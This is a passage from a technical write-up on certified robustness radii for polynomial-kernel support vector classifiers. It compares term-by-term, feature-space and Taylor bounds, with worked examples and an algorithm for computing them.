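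Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003), in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, recommend scaling every feature to [−1, 1] or [0, 1] for related reasons. They warn that at high degrees, polynomial kernel values may go to infinity if the number being raised to the power d is above 1, or to zero if it is below 1. L contains the same number raised to the power d − 1.

The degree d appears in L both as a factor and as an exponent. If all dot products are at most 1 in absolute value and c = 0, the slope of z^d is at most d. *Quantum Alphatron* (2021) proves a similar result for a related kernel, the average of the powers 1, z, …, z^d. That kernel's Lipschitz constant grows at most linearly in d when |z| ≤ 1, but the bound grows like d·z₀^d if |z| can reach some z₀ > 1.

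An offset can push the number above 1 even when the data are well scaled. With c = 1, the largest slope is d·2^(d−1), which is 4 at degree 2, 12 at degree 3 and 2,304 at degree 9. But the largest kernel value also rises, from 1 to 2^d, so the largest slope relative to that value is d/2, half what it was without the offset.

### Using the parameters of LIBSVM and scikit-learn

Both libraries use the kernel (γ x·y + r₀)^d. One can convert it to the standard form, but it is easier to put γ and r₀ into the bound and leave the stored coefficients alone. With a_i = γ x_i·x + r₀,

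ω(r) = Σ |β_i| [(|a_i| + γr‖x_i‖_*)^d − |a_i|^d],

L = dγ Σ |β_i| ‖x_i‖_* (γ‖x_i‖_*(‖x‖ + r) + r₀)^(d−1).

These formulas assume γ > 0, and L also assumes r₀ ≥ 0. For a negative r₀, use |r₀| in L.

The value of γ has to come from the trained model, because libraries use different defaults. Chang and Lin's *LIBSVM* defaults to d = 3, r₀ = 0 and γ = 1/n. The documentation of scikit-learn's *SVC* class gives the same degree and offset, but since version 0.22 its default γ has been 1/(n·Var), where Var is the variance of the entries in the training data. If that variance is 0.1, γ is ten times as large as in LIBSVM. With the same coefficients and degree 3, L is a thousand times as large.

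LIBSVM's default γ suits data scaled to [−1, 1], where every vector has ℓ2 length at most √n and so |γ x_i·x| ≤ 1. The Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 perturbations is then at most

(dCN/√n)(1 + r/√n)^(d−1).

For 784 pixels, 1,000 support vectors, C = 1 and d = 3, this bound is about 107 when r is small. An input with a margin of 1 therefore gets a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.009, which is small compared with the maximum image length of 28. Using the actual coefficients, vector lengths and dot products will usually give a larger radius, often much larger.

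With more than two classes, scikit-learn stores the coefficients of all the pairwise machines in one array, in a layout that its user guide calls "somewhat hard to grasp". If classes and rows are numbered from zero, the machine that separates classes i < j has the coefficients for class i's support vectors in row j − 1 and those for class j's in row i. The selected coefficients should sum to zero up to the solver's tolerance, which is a quick check that the rows are right. The margins must come from the same machines. By default, `decision_function` returns one transformed score per class, but it returns the pairwise scores when `decision_function_shape='ovo'` is set.

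### When support vectors cancel

Two nearly identical support vectors with opposite coefficients almost cancel in the score, but the bound adds their contributions. Take the kernel (x·y)² in the plane and two training points, (1, 0.01) with label +1 and (1, −0.01) with label −1. If C is large enough, training gives coefficients of +2500 and −2500 and a bias of zero, and for an input (u, v) the score is

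2500[(u + 0.01v)² − (u − 0.01v)²] = 100uv.

The u² terms cancel. At the input (1, 1) the score is 100, and the prediction changes only where u or v reaches zero, so the exact ℓ2 radius is 1. The bound is about 2500(4r + 2r²), which reaches 100 at r ≈ 0.00995, so the certified radius is about a hundredth of the exact one. Bounding only decreases in the score barely helps, because the first term can fall, and the second can pull the score down, at almost the same rate. The coarser bound used by Maggioni and Spinelli gives 0.007.

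The bound becomes arbitrarily loose as the training points move closer together. If their second coordinates are ε and −ε, the coefficients are ±1/(4ε²) and the certified radius at (1, 1) is about ε, while the exact radius remains 1.

Such pairs are common in trained classifiers. Support vectors tend to lie near the boundary, where the two classes meet. When two opposing points are close together, the classifier needs large coefficients to separate them.

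Ranzato and Zanella describe the same loss in interval arithmetic, where it is called the dependency problem. If x lies between −1 and 1, an interval calculation of x − x treats the two occurrences of x as independent and returns the range −2 to 2. In a kernel sum, each input coordinate occurs once for every support vector. For a linear kernel, they avoid the problem by first adding up the vectors β_i x_i, so that each input coordinate occurs only once.

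In the linear case, the bound also depends on where the data lie relative to the origin. If the support vectors are at 100 and 101 on a line, training gives them coefficients of −2 and +2. The true slope is 2, but the bound is 2 × 100 + 2 × 101 = 402. Subtracting 100.5 from every input moves the support vectors to −0.5 and +0.5, which leaves the classifier otherwise unchanged and reduces the bound to exactly 2. With a polynomial kernel, centring the data changes the trained classifier, so it must be done before training, and it may not tighten the bound. For the kernel (x·y)², for example, x_i and −x_i have the same effect, so two support vectors on opposite sides of the origin can still cancel.

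The training run in the LIBSVM FAQ gives an idea of how large the loss can be. Its objective was −100.88, and the FAQ gives the formula ‖w‖² = 2(objective + Σα_i). Under LIBSVM's default settings, C = 1 and a Gaussian kernel, every support vector has length 1 in feature space. The lengths of the vectors β_i φ(x_i) then add up to at least 107, but their sum w has length at most 7.9. A polynomial kernel would give different numbers. In the two-point example above, the lengths add up to about 5,000, but ‖w‖ is only 71. A bound based on ‖w‖ keeps the cancellation and raises the certified radius at (1, 1) from 0.00995 to 0.43.

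## Bounding the change through feature space

Bounding each support vector's contribution separately ignores any cancellation between them. The feature map φ offers a way to keep it, because the score is linear in the features:

f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b, with w = Σ β_i φ(x_i).

When the input moves by δ, the score changes by ⟨w, φ(x + δ) − φ(x)⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

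|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

The feature-space norm ‖w‖ depends only on the trained classifier, while the distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ) depends only on the kernel, the input x and the perturbation δ. ‖w‖ already reflects all the cancellation between support vectors, because it is computed after their contributions are summed.

### The norm as a Lipschitz constant

Both factors can be computed without writing out any features. Expanding the square gives the distance between two feature vectors in terms of the kernel alone:

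‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y).

This distance is called the kernel metric. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves that it is the same for every feature map that produces the kernel, so it doesn't matter how one orders or scales the monomials in φ. The Cauchy–Schwarz step also holds for any kernel on any set. Fiedler states the general result that every function ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is Lipschitz with respect to the kernel metric, with Lipschitz constant ‖w‖.

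This is not yet a robustness guarantee, because the kernel metric does not measure how far apart the inputs themselves are. Fiedler warns that even a Lipschitz kernel does not directly give Lipschitz functions. For example, under the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), two inputs at a small distance s are about √(2s) apart in feature space, and the ratio √(2s)/s grows without limit as s shrinks. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the feature map of this kernel has no Lipschitz constant, while that of the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ²‖x − y‖²/2) has the constant γ over the whole input space. The feature maps of polynomial kernels of degree two or more, like the scores, have a Lipschitz constant only on bounded regions.

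The norm itself takes one calculation after training. The definition ‖w‖² = Σ_ij β_i β_j k(x_i, x_j) requires a kernel value for every pair of support vectors. Since ⟨w, φ(x_i)⟩ = f(x_i) − b and the coefficients sum to zero, the double sum reduces to

‖w‖² = Σ β_i f(x_i).

In the one-dimensional example with support vectors 1 and 7, the scores at those points are −1 and +1, and the coefficients are −1/1152 and +1/1152. This gives ‖w‖² = 2/1152 and ‖w‖ = 1/24.

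The short formula also limits how large ‖w‖ can be. At the optimum of the training problem, every support vector lies on the edge of the strip or needs an allowance, so y_i f(x_i) ≤ 1. Each term β_i f(x_i) is then at most |β_i|, and therefore

‖w‖² ≤ Σ |β_i|.

The term-by-term bound from the previous section grows in proportion to the total size of the coefficients, while the feature-space bound grows at most with the square root of that total.

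### How far the feature map can move

It remains to bound ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all perturbations of size at most r. Norms of inputs and perturbations are ℓ2 norms from here on, unless stated otherwise. For c = 0, Proposition 1 of Maggioni and Spinelli gives

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ (‖x‖ + r)^d − ‖x‖^d.

The proof is easiest if we take φ(x) to be the list of all n^d ordered products of d coordinates of x, with repetitions allowed. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) is (x·y)^d, so φ is a valid feature map.

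For degree 2, each entry of φ(x + δ) is a product

(x_k + δ_k)(x_l + δ_l) = x_k x_l + x_k δ_l + δ_k x_l + δ_k δ_l.

The products x_k x_l make up φ(x), so they cancel in φ(x + δ) − φ(x). This leaves the sum of three lists, with entries x_k δ_l, δ_k x_l and δ_k δ_l. The list of all products of the coordinates of two vectors has a Euclidean norm equal to the product of the vectors' norms, so the three norms are ‖x‖‖δ‖, ‖δ‖‖x‖ and ‖δ‖². By the triangle inequality, if ‖δ‖ ≤ r, then φ moves by at most 2‖x‖r + r², which equals (‖x‖ + r)² − ‖x‖².

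For degree d, expanding the product gives 2^d lists. Of these, (d choose k) contain k factors from δ and d − k from x, and each of those has length ‖x‖^(d−k)‖δ‖^k. By the binomial theorem, the lengths of all the lists except the one without δ add up to (‖x‖ + ‖δ‖)^d − ‖x‖^d.

No smaller bound holds for every δ. If δ = tx with t ≥ 0, then φ(x + δ) = (1 + t)^d φ(x), and the distance between φ(x + δ) and φ(x) equals the bound. A perturbation of a given size therefore changes φ the most when it moves the input directly away from the origin.

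The published proof of Proposition 1 contains an invalid step. Maggioni and Spinelli expand the squared distance into kernel values and replace x·δ with its upper bound ‖x‖‖δ‖ throughout. One kernel value is subtracted, so the replacement there lowers the total, although the proof requires an upper bound. The argument with lists of products avoids this step and confirms the result.

An offset c > 0 adds features of lower degree. The binomial theorem splits the kernel into

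(x·y + c)^d = Σ_{j=0}^{d} (d choose j) c^(d−j) (x·y)^j,

so the feature vector consists of one block for each degree j, and squared distances add across blocks. The block for j = 0 is constant. Applying the result for c = 0 to each of the others gives

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² ≤ Σ_{j=1}^{d} (d choose j) c^(d−j) [(‖x‖ + r)^j − ‖x‖^j]².

An outward push reaches the limit in every block at once, so this bound is also the best possible. For degree 2 it is

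(2‖x‖r + r²)² + 2cr².

For two points on the same ray, at distances X and Y = X + r from the origin, the squared distance in feature space is (X² + c)² − 2(XY + c)² + (Y² + c)², which simplifies to (Y² − X²)² + 2c(Y − X)². Since Y² − X² = 2Xr + r², this equals the earlier expression.

The bound ω(r) on the change in output is ‖w‖ times the square root of this sum. It depends on the input only through ‖x‖, so once ‖w‖ is stored, bisection for a radius no longer needs a pass over the support vectors at each step.

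For the kernel (γ x·y + r₀)^d of LIBSVM and scikit-learn, the same formulas apply with c = r₀ once ‖x‖ and r are both multiplied by √γ. In the earlier example with LIBSVM's default γ (784 features, 1,000 support vectors, C = 1, degree 3), the cap on the coefficients alone certified an ℓ2 radius of about 0.009 at a margin of 1. The same information gives ‖w‖ ≤ √1000 ≈ 31.6. No scaled input is longer than 1, so the certified radius is at least

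28 · [(1 + 1/31.6)^(1/3) − 1] ≈ 0.29,

about thirty times as large.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the feature-space bound uses √n·r in place of r, which can eliminate the advantage. However, φ moves as far as this bound allows only if all coordinates of x have the same absolute value.

### Neither bound is always tighter

For two nearly identical support vectors with opposite labels, the feature-space bound certified a radius of 0.43, while the term-by-term bound certified 0.00995. The term-by-term bound can certify the larger radius when the support vectors point in different directions. One example is the kernel (x·y)² in the plane with training points (1, 0), labeled +1, and (0, 1), labeled −1. Training gives coefficients +1 and −1 and a bias of zero, so the score for an input (u, v) is u² − v².

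At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1. The nearest points where the prediction changes are (½, ½) and (½, −½), so the exact radius is 0.707. The term-by-term bound is (1 + r)² − 1 + r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.366. Counting only decreases in the score raises the certified radius to 0.5. The feature-space bound is √2(2r + r²), which reaches 1 at r = 0.307.

The term-by-term bound is tighter here because it uses the dot product of the input with each support vector. The second support vector is perpendicular to the input, so a small move of length r changes its kernel value by at most r². The feature-space bound uses only ‖w‖ and ‖x‖, so it would be the same for a classifier of equal norm whose weight vector pointed along φ(x).

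Both bounds are valid, so the larger of the two radii is a valid certificate. Computing both takes little more work than computing the term-by-term bound alone.

### Stretching along and across the input

The perturbation that changes φ the most points directly away from the origin, but most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given input. For small perturbations, a matrix G(x) describes how much φ stretches each direction at x. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) derives this matrix by expanding the squared feature-space distance between x and x + δ to second order in δ, which gives δᵀG(x)δ. The entries of G(x) are the mixed second derivatives of k(x, y), one in a coordinate of x and one in a coordinate of y, evaluated at y = x.

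For the polynomial kernel, the derivative in y_l is d(x·y + c)^(d−1) x_l. Differentiating this in x_k and setting y = x gives

G(x) = d(‖x‖² + c)^(d−1) I + d(d − 1)(‖x‖² + c)^(d−2) xxᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The second term vanishes for any δ perpendicular to x. The local stretch of φ is therefore

- across x: √(d(‖x‖² + c)^(d−1));
- along x: √(d(‖x‖² + c)^(d−2)(d‖x‖² + c)).

For c = 0, φ stretches small steps perpendicular to x by √d·‖x‖^(d−1) and small steps along x by d‖x‖^(d−1). This agrees with the matrix that Cho and Saul list for this kernel and credit to Burges. At unit length and degree 9, the stretch is 3 perpendicular to x and 9 along it. A positive offset c reduces the ratio between the two. With c = 1, d = 3 and unit length, the stretch is 3.46 perpendicular to x and 4.90 along it, a ratio of 1.41, compared with 1.73 when c = 0.

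Reverdi and colleagues prove that the largest stretch over an open convex region is the exact Lipschitz constant of φ there. For inputs of length up to R, the largest stretch is along x at the edge of the region, so the constant is

√(d(R² + c)^(d−2)(dR² + c)).

Multiplying the Lipschitz constant of φ on the region by ‖w‖ gives a Lipschitz constant for the score there. Like other constants for a whole region, it is looser than a direct bound on how far φ(x) moves in total. With d = 2, c = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, a perturbation of size 1 moves φ(x) by at most 3.32, while the constant of φ for R = 2 gives a bound of 4.24.

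Two published shortcuts for polynomial kernels are unsafe for certification. One is in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), which correctly notes that the feature-space distance grows faster than linearly on an unbounded domain, and gives a constant for bounded ones. For the kernel (xy + 1)² and R = 1, that constant is 1.41, which is too small. The inputs 1 and 0.9 are 0.1 apart and their feature vectors are 0.237 apart, so the constant must be at least about 2.37. The formula above gives 2.45.

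*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lists an input radius proportional to ρ^(1/d) within which the feature vector should move at most ρ. Its appendix proves the converse, that if the feature vector moves at most ρ, the input stays within that radius. For the same kernel and ρ = 0.01, the listed radius allows the input to move from 1 to 1.1, which shifts the feature vector by 0.25, well above ρ.

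The smaller sideways stretch is especially useful when a pipeline rescales every input to length 1 before applying the kernel. A push straight outward then has no effect, because rescaling undoes it. For two unit vectors at distance s, the dot product is 1 − s²/2, so with c = 0 the squared distance in feature space is

2 − 2(1 − s²/2)^d ≤ ds².

The score therefore has the Lipschitz constant √d·‖w‖ on the unit sphere, instead of d‖w‖ on the unit ball.

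A radius s on the sphere must still be converted to a radius around the original input x. A perturbation of size r can turn x through an angle whose sine is at most r/‖x‖, so a radius s ≤ √2 on the sphere guarantees a radius of ‖x‖·s·√(1 − s²/4) before rescaling. For small s this is almost exactly s‖x‖.

### Why a wide margin can give a small radius

Dividing the score margin by ‖w‖ gives the distance in feature space from φ(x) to the hyperplane where the score is zero. Support vector training is designed to make this distance large. A wide margin in feature space does not by itself make a classifier robust, because an attacker moves the input, and a small move of the input can cause a large move in feature space.

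Suppose c = 0, ‖x‖ = 1 and m/‖w‖ = 0.1. The table gives the size of the perturbation that moves φ(x) by 0.1 when it points outward along x and when it is perpendicular to x.

| Degree | Outward | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.033 |

The outward column gives the certified radius, (1 + 0.1)^(1/d) − 1, which is also the exact radius for a classifier whose w points directly away from φ(x). For the same margin in feature space, the certified radius at degree 9 is about a ninth of that at degree 1. If inputs are rescaled to length 1, the perpendicular column applies almost exactly, and the radius shrinks only by a factor of three from degree 1 to degree 9.

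Longer inputs make the difference between the feature-space margin and the guaranteed radius much larger. If ‖x‖ = 10 and d = 3, a feature-space margin of 0.1 guarantees a radius of only 0.00033. Comparing m/‖w‖ between kernels of different degree, or between differently scaled data sets, is therefore a poor way to judge which classifier is more robust.

Hein and Andriushchenko raise a related objection to penalising ‖w‖² in training. They note that, for kernels that depend only on x − y, this also penalises higher-order derivatives of the score, which they consider irrelevant to robustness. They instead penalise the gradients of score differences at the training points.

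The same mismatch occurs with a polynomial kernel. For c = 0, ‖w‖ is the Frobenius norm of the polynomial's coefficients, so it includes coefficients that don't affect the slope near a particular input.

### The worst case over a ball in feature space

Several robust training methods guard against every feature vector within distance ρ of φ(x), instead of every input within distance r of x. This makes the worst case easy to find. If the feature vector moves by ζ with ‖ζ‖ ≤ ρ, the score changes by ⟨w, ζ⟩. This change is at least −ρ‖w‖, with equality at ζ = −ρw/‖w‖.

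Ribeiro and colleagues use this fact for regression with squared error, where the largest loss over the ball is (|y − f(x)| + ρ‖w‖)² for a model without a bias. They contrast this closed form with the search for the worst input perturbation, which is a non-concave problem and generally intractable.

Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, likewise penalise a norm of the whole weight vector. They consider it difficult to bound the image of an input ball under an implicit feature map, and replace φ with an explicit approximation. A polynomial kernel does not need this approximation, since Proposition 1 gives a suitable ρ for any r.

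Theorem 1 of Maggioni and Spinelli uses that ρ but multiplies it by the sum Σ |β_i| √k(x_i, x_i) instead of ‖w‖. Since √k(x_i, x_i) is the length of φ(x_i), the triangle inequality gives

‖w‖ = ‖Σ β_i φ(x_i)‖ ≤ Σ |β_i| √k(x_i, x_i).

The two sides are equal only if all the vectors β_i φ(x_i) point in the same direction. When the degree is even, kernel values are never negative, so two of these vectors can't point in the same direction if their coefficients have opposite signs. The sum of the lengths is therefore strictly larger than ‖w‖ for any classifier with coefficients of both signs. Even without cancellation, the sum can be much larger than ‖w‖. For 1,000 perpendicular vectors of equal length, it is √1000, or about 32, times ‖w‖.

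Replacing the sum with ‖w‖ would loosen their training constraint while preserving the guarantee. The constraint would still be convex but no longer linear, so their linear-programming version would become a second-order cone program, which takes more work to solve.

Even the constraint with ρ‖w‖ would be stricter than robustness requires, because most points of the feature-space ball do not correspond to any input. The inputs have n dimensions, so their images φ(x) form a surface of at most n dimensions. For 784-pixel images and a degree-2 kernel with c = 0, that surface lies in a space of 307,720 dimensions, and the ball extends in all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prove only that the worst loss over the ball is at least as large as the worst loss over the inputs that φ maps into it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* similarly points out that some probability distributions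 near the data in feature space do not come from any distribution of inputs.

The score u² − v² shows how much this loosens the bound. Its feature map is φ(u, v) = (u², v², √2·uv), and w = (1, −1, 0). The input (1, 0) has the feature vector (1, 0, 0), and the nearest point of the hyperplane is (½, ½, 0), at distance 0.707. No input maps to that point, since it would require u² = v² = ½ and uv = 0. The nearest point of the hyperplane that an input does map to is (0.25, 0.25, 0.354), the image of (½, ½), at distance 0.866.

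Using 0.866 instead of 0.707 would raise the certified radius at (1, 0) only from 0.307 to 0.366, still far below the exact radius of 0.707. The rest of the loss comes from treating every perturbation as an outward push. An outward push of length 0.707 would move φ by 1.91, but the perturbation of that length that reaches the boundary goes inward and sideways and moves φ by only 0.866.

A bound based on the score's gradient can account for the direction. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) calls constraining the feature-space norm a "quick but primitive solution" for controlling the slope and reports that an estimate built from gradients at sampled points is significantly closer to the true Lipschitz constant.

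## Local bounds from the derivatives at the input

The gradient of the score at an input gives the slope in every direction, after all the cancellation between support vectors. For any kernel classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko write its squared length as a double sum over training points:

‖∇f(y)‖² = Σ_ij β_i β_j ∇k(x_i, y)·∇k(x_j, y),

where ∇ differentiates with respect to y. They evaluate this sum only for the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). For the polynomial kernel, ∇k(x_i, y) = d(x_i·y + c)^(d−1) x_i, so

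‖∇f(y)‖² = d² Σ_ij β_i β_j (x_i·y + c)^(d−1) (x_j·y + c)^(d−1) (x_i·x_j).

The earlier example shows this cancellation. It has two nearly identical support vectors, (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), with coefficients ±2500 and the kernel (x·y)². At the input (1, 1), the two terms with i = j add up to about 50,010,000, and the two cross terms subtract about 49,990,000. The remaining 20,000 is the square of the slope, so the slope is about 141.4, which matches the value computed directly from the score 100uv.

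### Bounding the gradient over a ball

Theorem 2.1 uses the steepest slope within a distance R of x, not just the slope at x. Hein and Andriushchenko bound each term of the double sum separately. For the Gaussian kernel, each term has two factors that depend on y: the dot product (y − x_i)·(y − x_j) and a product of two exponentials. They derive the exact range of each factor over the ball and combine the two ranges into limits on the term. They use the upper limit when β_iβ_j is positive and the lower limit when it is negative.

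They call the result "not very tight" because bounding a sum element by element is pessimistic. As with the term-by-term bound on the score, no single point is the worst for every term, and even within one term, the two factors can peak at different points.

The same method is simpler for the polynomial kernel. The factor x_i·x_j does not depend on y, and x_i·y + c stays within R‖x_i‖ of its value at x. The bound is exact at R = 0 but quickly loses the cancellation as R grows. In the example, at R = 0.01, the bound on the slope is 1,421, while the steepest slope in the ball is 142. The certified radius is 0.037. With the true steepest slope, Theorem 2.1 would give 0.52. The exact radius is 1.

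Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments on MNIST digits show a similarly large gap. For a Gaussian-kernel classifier with the standard penalty on ‖w‖², the guaranteed ℓ2 radius averaged 0.058, while their attack needed an average change of 1.91. They think the loose bound is the most likely reason for the weak guarantees. The guarantees also took so much computation that they could compute them only for the best parameter settings. With 60,000 training points, the double sum can have 3.6 billion terms, and the limits on them change with every trial value of R.

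### Using the whole Taylor expansion

For a polynomial, there is no need to bound the gradient over a ball, because the derivatives at x determine the score everywhere. With a_i = x_i·x + c, the binomial theorem gives the exact change:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σ_{k=1}^{d} (d choose k) Σ_i β_i a_i^(d−k) (x_i·δ)^k.

The term-by-term bound took absolute values before adding over the support vectors. Adding first, separately for each k, keeps the cancellation between support vectors. We then need a number g_k for each k such that the k-th term is at most g_k‖δ‖^k in absolute value, where ‖δ‖ is again the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

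For k = 1, the term is ∇f(x)·δ, so g_1 = ‖∇f(x)‖.

For k = 2, the term is δᵀMδ, where M is the n × n matrix

M = (d choose 2) Σ_i β_i a_i^(d−2) x_i x_iᵀ,

which is half the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). The best possible g_2 is the spectral norm of M, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

For k ≥ 3, the coefficients form a tensor, an array with k indices instead of two. The best possible g_k is again a spectral norm, but it is hard to compute. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller, so it is a valid substitute. It requires only the dot products between support vectors:

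g_k = (d choose k) √( Σ_ij β_i β_j a_i^(d−k) a_j^(d−k) (x_i·x_j)^k ).

The output-change bound is therefore ω(r) = g_1 r + g_2 r² + … + g_d r^d. All its coefficients are non-negative, so it increases with r, and the certified radius is the only positive root of

m(x) = g_1 r + g_2 r² + … + g_d r^d.

The derivative of ω, g_1 + 2g_2 r + … + d·g_d r^(d−1), is a Lipschitz constant for the score on the ball of radius r.

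In the example with nearly identical support vectors, the gradient at (1, 1) has length 141.4 and the quadratic term is 100δ_1δ_2, so g_2 = 50. The equation 141.4r + 50r² = 100 gives r = 0.586. Moving the two training points closer together multiplies the margin, g_1 and g_2 by the same factor, so the certified radius stays at 0.586, while the radius from the term-by-term bound would shrink to zero.

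A cubic example uses all three kinds of coefficient. The six training points are the corners of a regular hexagon around the origin, starting at (1, 0), with alternating labels, and the kernel is (x·y)³. Training gives coefficients of ±2/3 and the score u³ − 3uv². At the input (1, 0), the margin is 1, the gradient is (3, 0), and M is diagonal with entries 3 and −3. g_3 is easiest to compute from the polynomial itself. *Chebyshev polynomials and best rank-one approximation ratio* (Agrachev, Kozhasov and Uschmajew, 2019) uses the fact that the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared monomial coefficients, each divided by the number of orders in which its factors can be written. Here the sum is 1² + 3²/3 = 4, so g_3 = 2. The equation 3r + 3r² + 2r³ = 1 gives r = 0.256, while the exact radius is 0.5.

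| Score and input | Term by term | Feature space | Taylor | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 25)/24 at 1 | 3.90 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (x² − 25)/24 at 7 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2 |
| 100uv at (1, 1) | 0.00995 | 0.43 | 0.586 | 1 |
| u² − v² at (1, 0) | 0.366 | 0.307 | 0.414 | 0.707 |
| u³ − 3uv² at (1, 0) | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.256 | 0.5 |

The Taylor radius is never smaller than the other two certified radii in the table. By the triangle inequality, g_k is at most (d choose k) Σ |β_i||a_i|^(d−k)‖x_i‖^k, and multiplying these bounds by r^k and summing over k gives the term-by-term bound. For c = 0, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g_k is at most (d choose k)‖w‖‖x‖^(d−k), and the same weighted sum gives the feature-space bound ‖w‖[(‖x‖ + r)^d − ‖x‖^d]. For c > 0, the same argument applies to each degree's block of features, and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz combines the blocks.

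### Counting only harmful curvature

If f(x) > 0, positive eigenvalues of M can only raise the score, so we can replace g_2 with the size of the most negative eigenvalue, or with zero if there is none. If f(x) < 0, we use the largest positive eigenvalue instead. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) makes the same replacement for neural networks. In the one-dimensional example at the point 7, the curvature is positive, so g_2 becomes zero and the certified radius rises from 1.54 to 1.71.

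The term-by-term bound that counts only harmful changes still certifies a larger radius in some cases, such as 1.89 at the point 7, so it is worth computing both radii and keeping the larger.

Researchers developed curvature certificates for smooth neural networks. Singla and Feizi, in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), obtained certified radii from bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian by convex optimisation. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, found a closed form. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance from x, the certified radius is

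(√(g_1² + 2Km) − g_1)/K.

For a kernel of degree 2, K = 2g_2, and the curvature-based radius is the root of m = g_1 r + g_2 r². The curvature-based radius is provably at least as large as the plain Lipschitz radius r_0 = m/L if K ≤ 2(m − g_1 r_0)/r_0².

Entesari and Fazlyab extend the expansion by one degree, using the Hessian at the input and a cubic remainder. A neural network generally has no finite Taylor expansion, so the remainder must account for all the higher derivatives. Their main technical contribution is a method for bounding it. For a polynomial kernel, the expansion ends at degree d, so there is no remainder to bound.

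### The algorithm and its cost

Some of the work doesn't depend on the input. A program can compute all the dot products x_i·x_j once, which takes about N²n multiplications, and store them. The tensor of degree d contains no a_i, so g_d is also the same for every input. The remaining steps are:

1. Compute a_i = x_i·x + c for every support vector, then the score and the margin m. This takes about nN multiplications.
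2. Add up the vector d Σ β_i a_i^(d−1) x_i and take its length, g_1. This takes another nN.
3. Form M and compute its eigenvalues to get g_2. This takes about n²N multiplications for the matrix and a small multiple of n³ for the eigenvalues. At degree 2, M is the same for every input, so it needs only one computation.
4. For each k from 3 to d − 1, compute g_k from the stored dot products. This takes about N² multiplications for each k.
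5. Find the root of m = g_1 r + … + g_d r^d by bisection, at a cost of about d multiplications per trial radius.

For 784 pixels and 1,000 support vectors, the third step takes roughly a billion operations, and the others take a few million at most. For the kernel (γ x·y + r₀)^d used in LIBSVM and scikit-learn, a_i becomes γ x_i·x + r₀, and each g_k gains a factor of γ^k.

Iterative methods such as Lanczos can estimate the largest eigenvalue without forming M, because multiplying M by a vector takes only about 2nN operations. Entesari and Fazlyab mention this option for large networks, though a full eigendecomposition ran faster in their experiments. Iterative methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early gives a g_2 that is too small and a radius that may be too large. A full eigendecomposition avoids this problem, as does the Frobenius norm of M, which gives a looser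 bound.

Rounding can also make a g_k too small. If the terms of the double sum nearly cancel, the computed total may be far too low or even negative. Computing g_1 from the gradient vector avoids squaring large numbers that later cancel. For k ≥ 3, before taking the square root, one can add to the total a margin proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values and to the unit roundoff.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, g_1 becomes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The bound remains valid if r is replaced with √n·r in the other terms, which multiplies each g_k by n^(k/2). Entesari and Fazlyab use this conversion for their quadratic and cubic terms. For the quadratic term, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of M is also valid and may be smaller. After the conversion, the Taylor bound can be looser than the term-by-term bound.

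### Near the boundary

As x approaches a boundary point where the gradient is not zero, the margin m tends to zero but g_1 does not. The first term then makes up nearly all of the bound, so the certified radius approaches m/g_1, as does the exact radius. A step of length t in the direction of steepest descent reduces the margin by at least g_1 t − g_2 t² − … − g_d t^d, so a step only slightly longer than m/g_1 reaches the boundary. To leading order, each radius differs from m/g_1 by at most g_2 m²/g_1³, so the ratio of the two radii tends to 1.

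In the one-dimensional example, the certified radius is 77% of the exact radius at 7, 98% at 5.1 and 99.8% at 5.01. A certificate that uses one constant for all inputs does not generally improve in this way.

The argument about a step down the slope also shows that the exact radius is at most the smallest t for which g_1 t − g_2 t² − … − g_d t^d reaches m, if such a t exists. Entesari and colleagues derive the version of this bound that uses gradient and curvature for neural networks, and call it an attack certificate. Together with the certified radius, the bound brackets the exact radius without a search for an attack.

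As the input approaches a boundary point where the gradient is zero, the ratio of the certified radius to the exact radius need not approach 1. For example, the boundary of the score 100uv consists of the two axes, and the gradient is zero at the origin, where they cross. At the input (t, t), the margin is 100t², g_1 is 141.4t and g_2 is 50, which gives a certified radius of 0.586t. The exact radius is t, so the certified radius is 58.6% of the exact radius however close the input is to the origin.

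### Dividing the margin by the gradient

The ratio m/g_1 takes one gradient to compute and is often a good estimate of the exact radius, but by itself it is not a guaranteed radius, because the slope can change away from x. In the one-dimensional example, the score at the point 1 is −1 and the slope is 1/12, so the ratio is 12, but the exact radius is only 4. At the point 0, the slope is zero and the ratio is infinite, although the exact radius is 5. The ratio can also be too small, as at the point 7, where it is 1.71 and the exact radius is 2.

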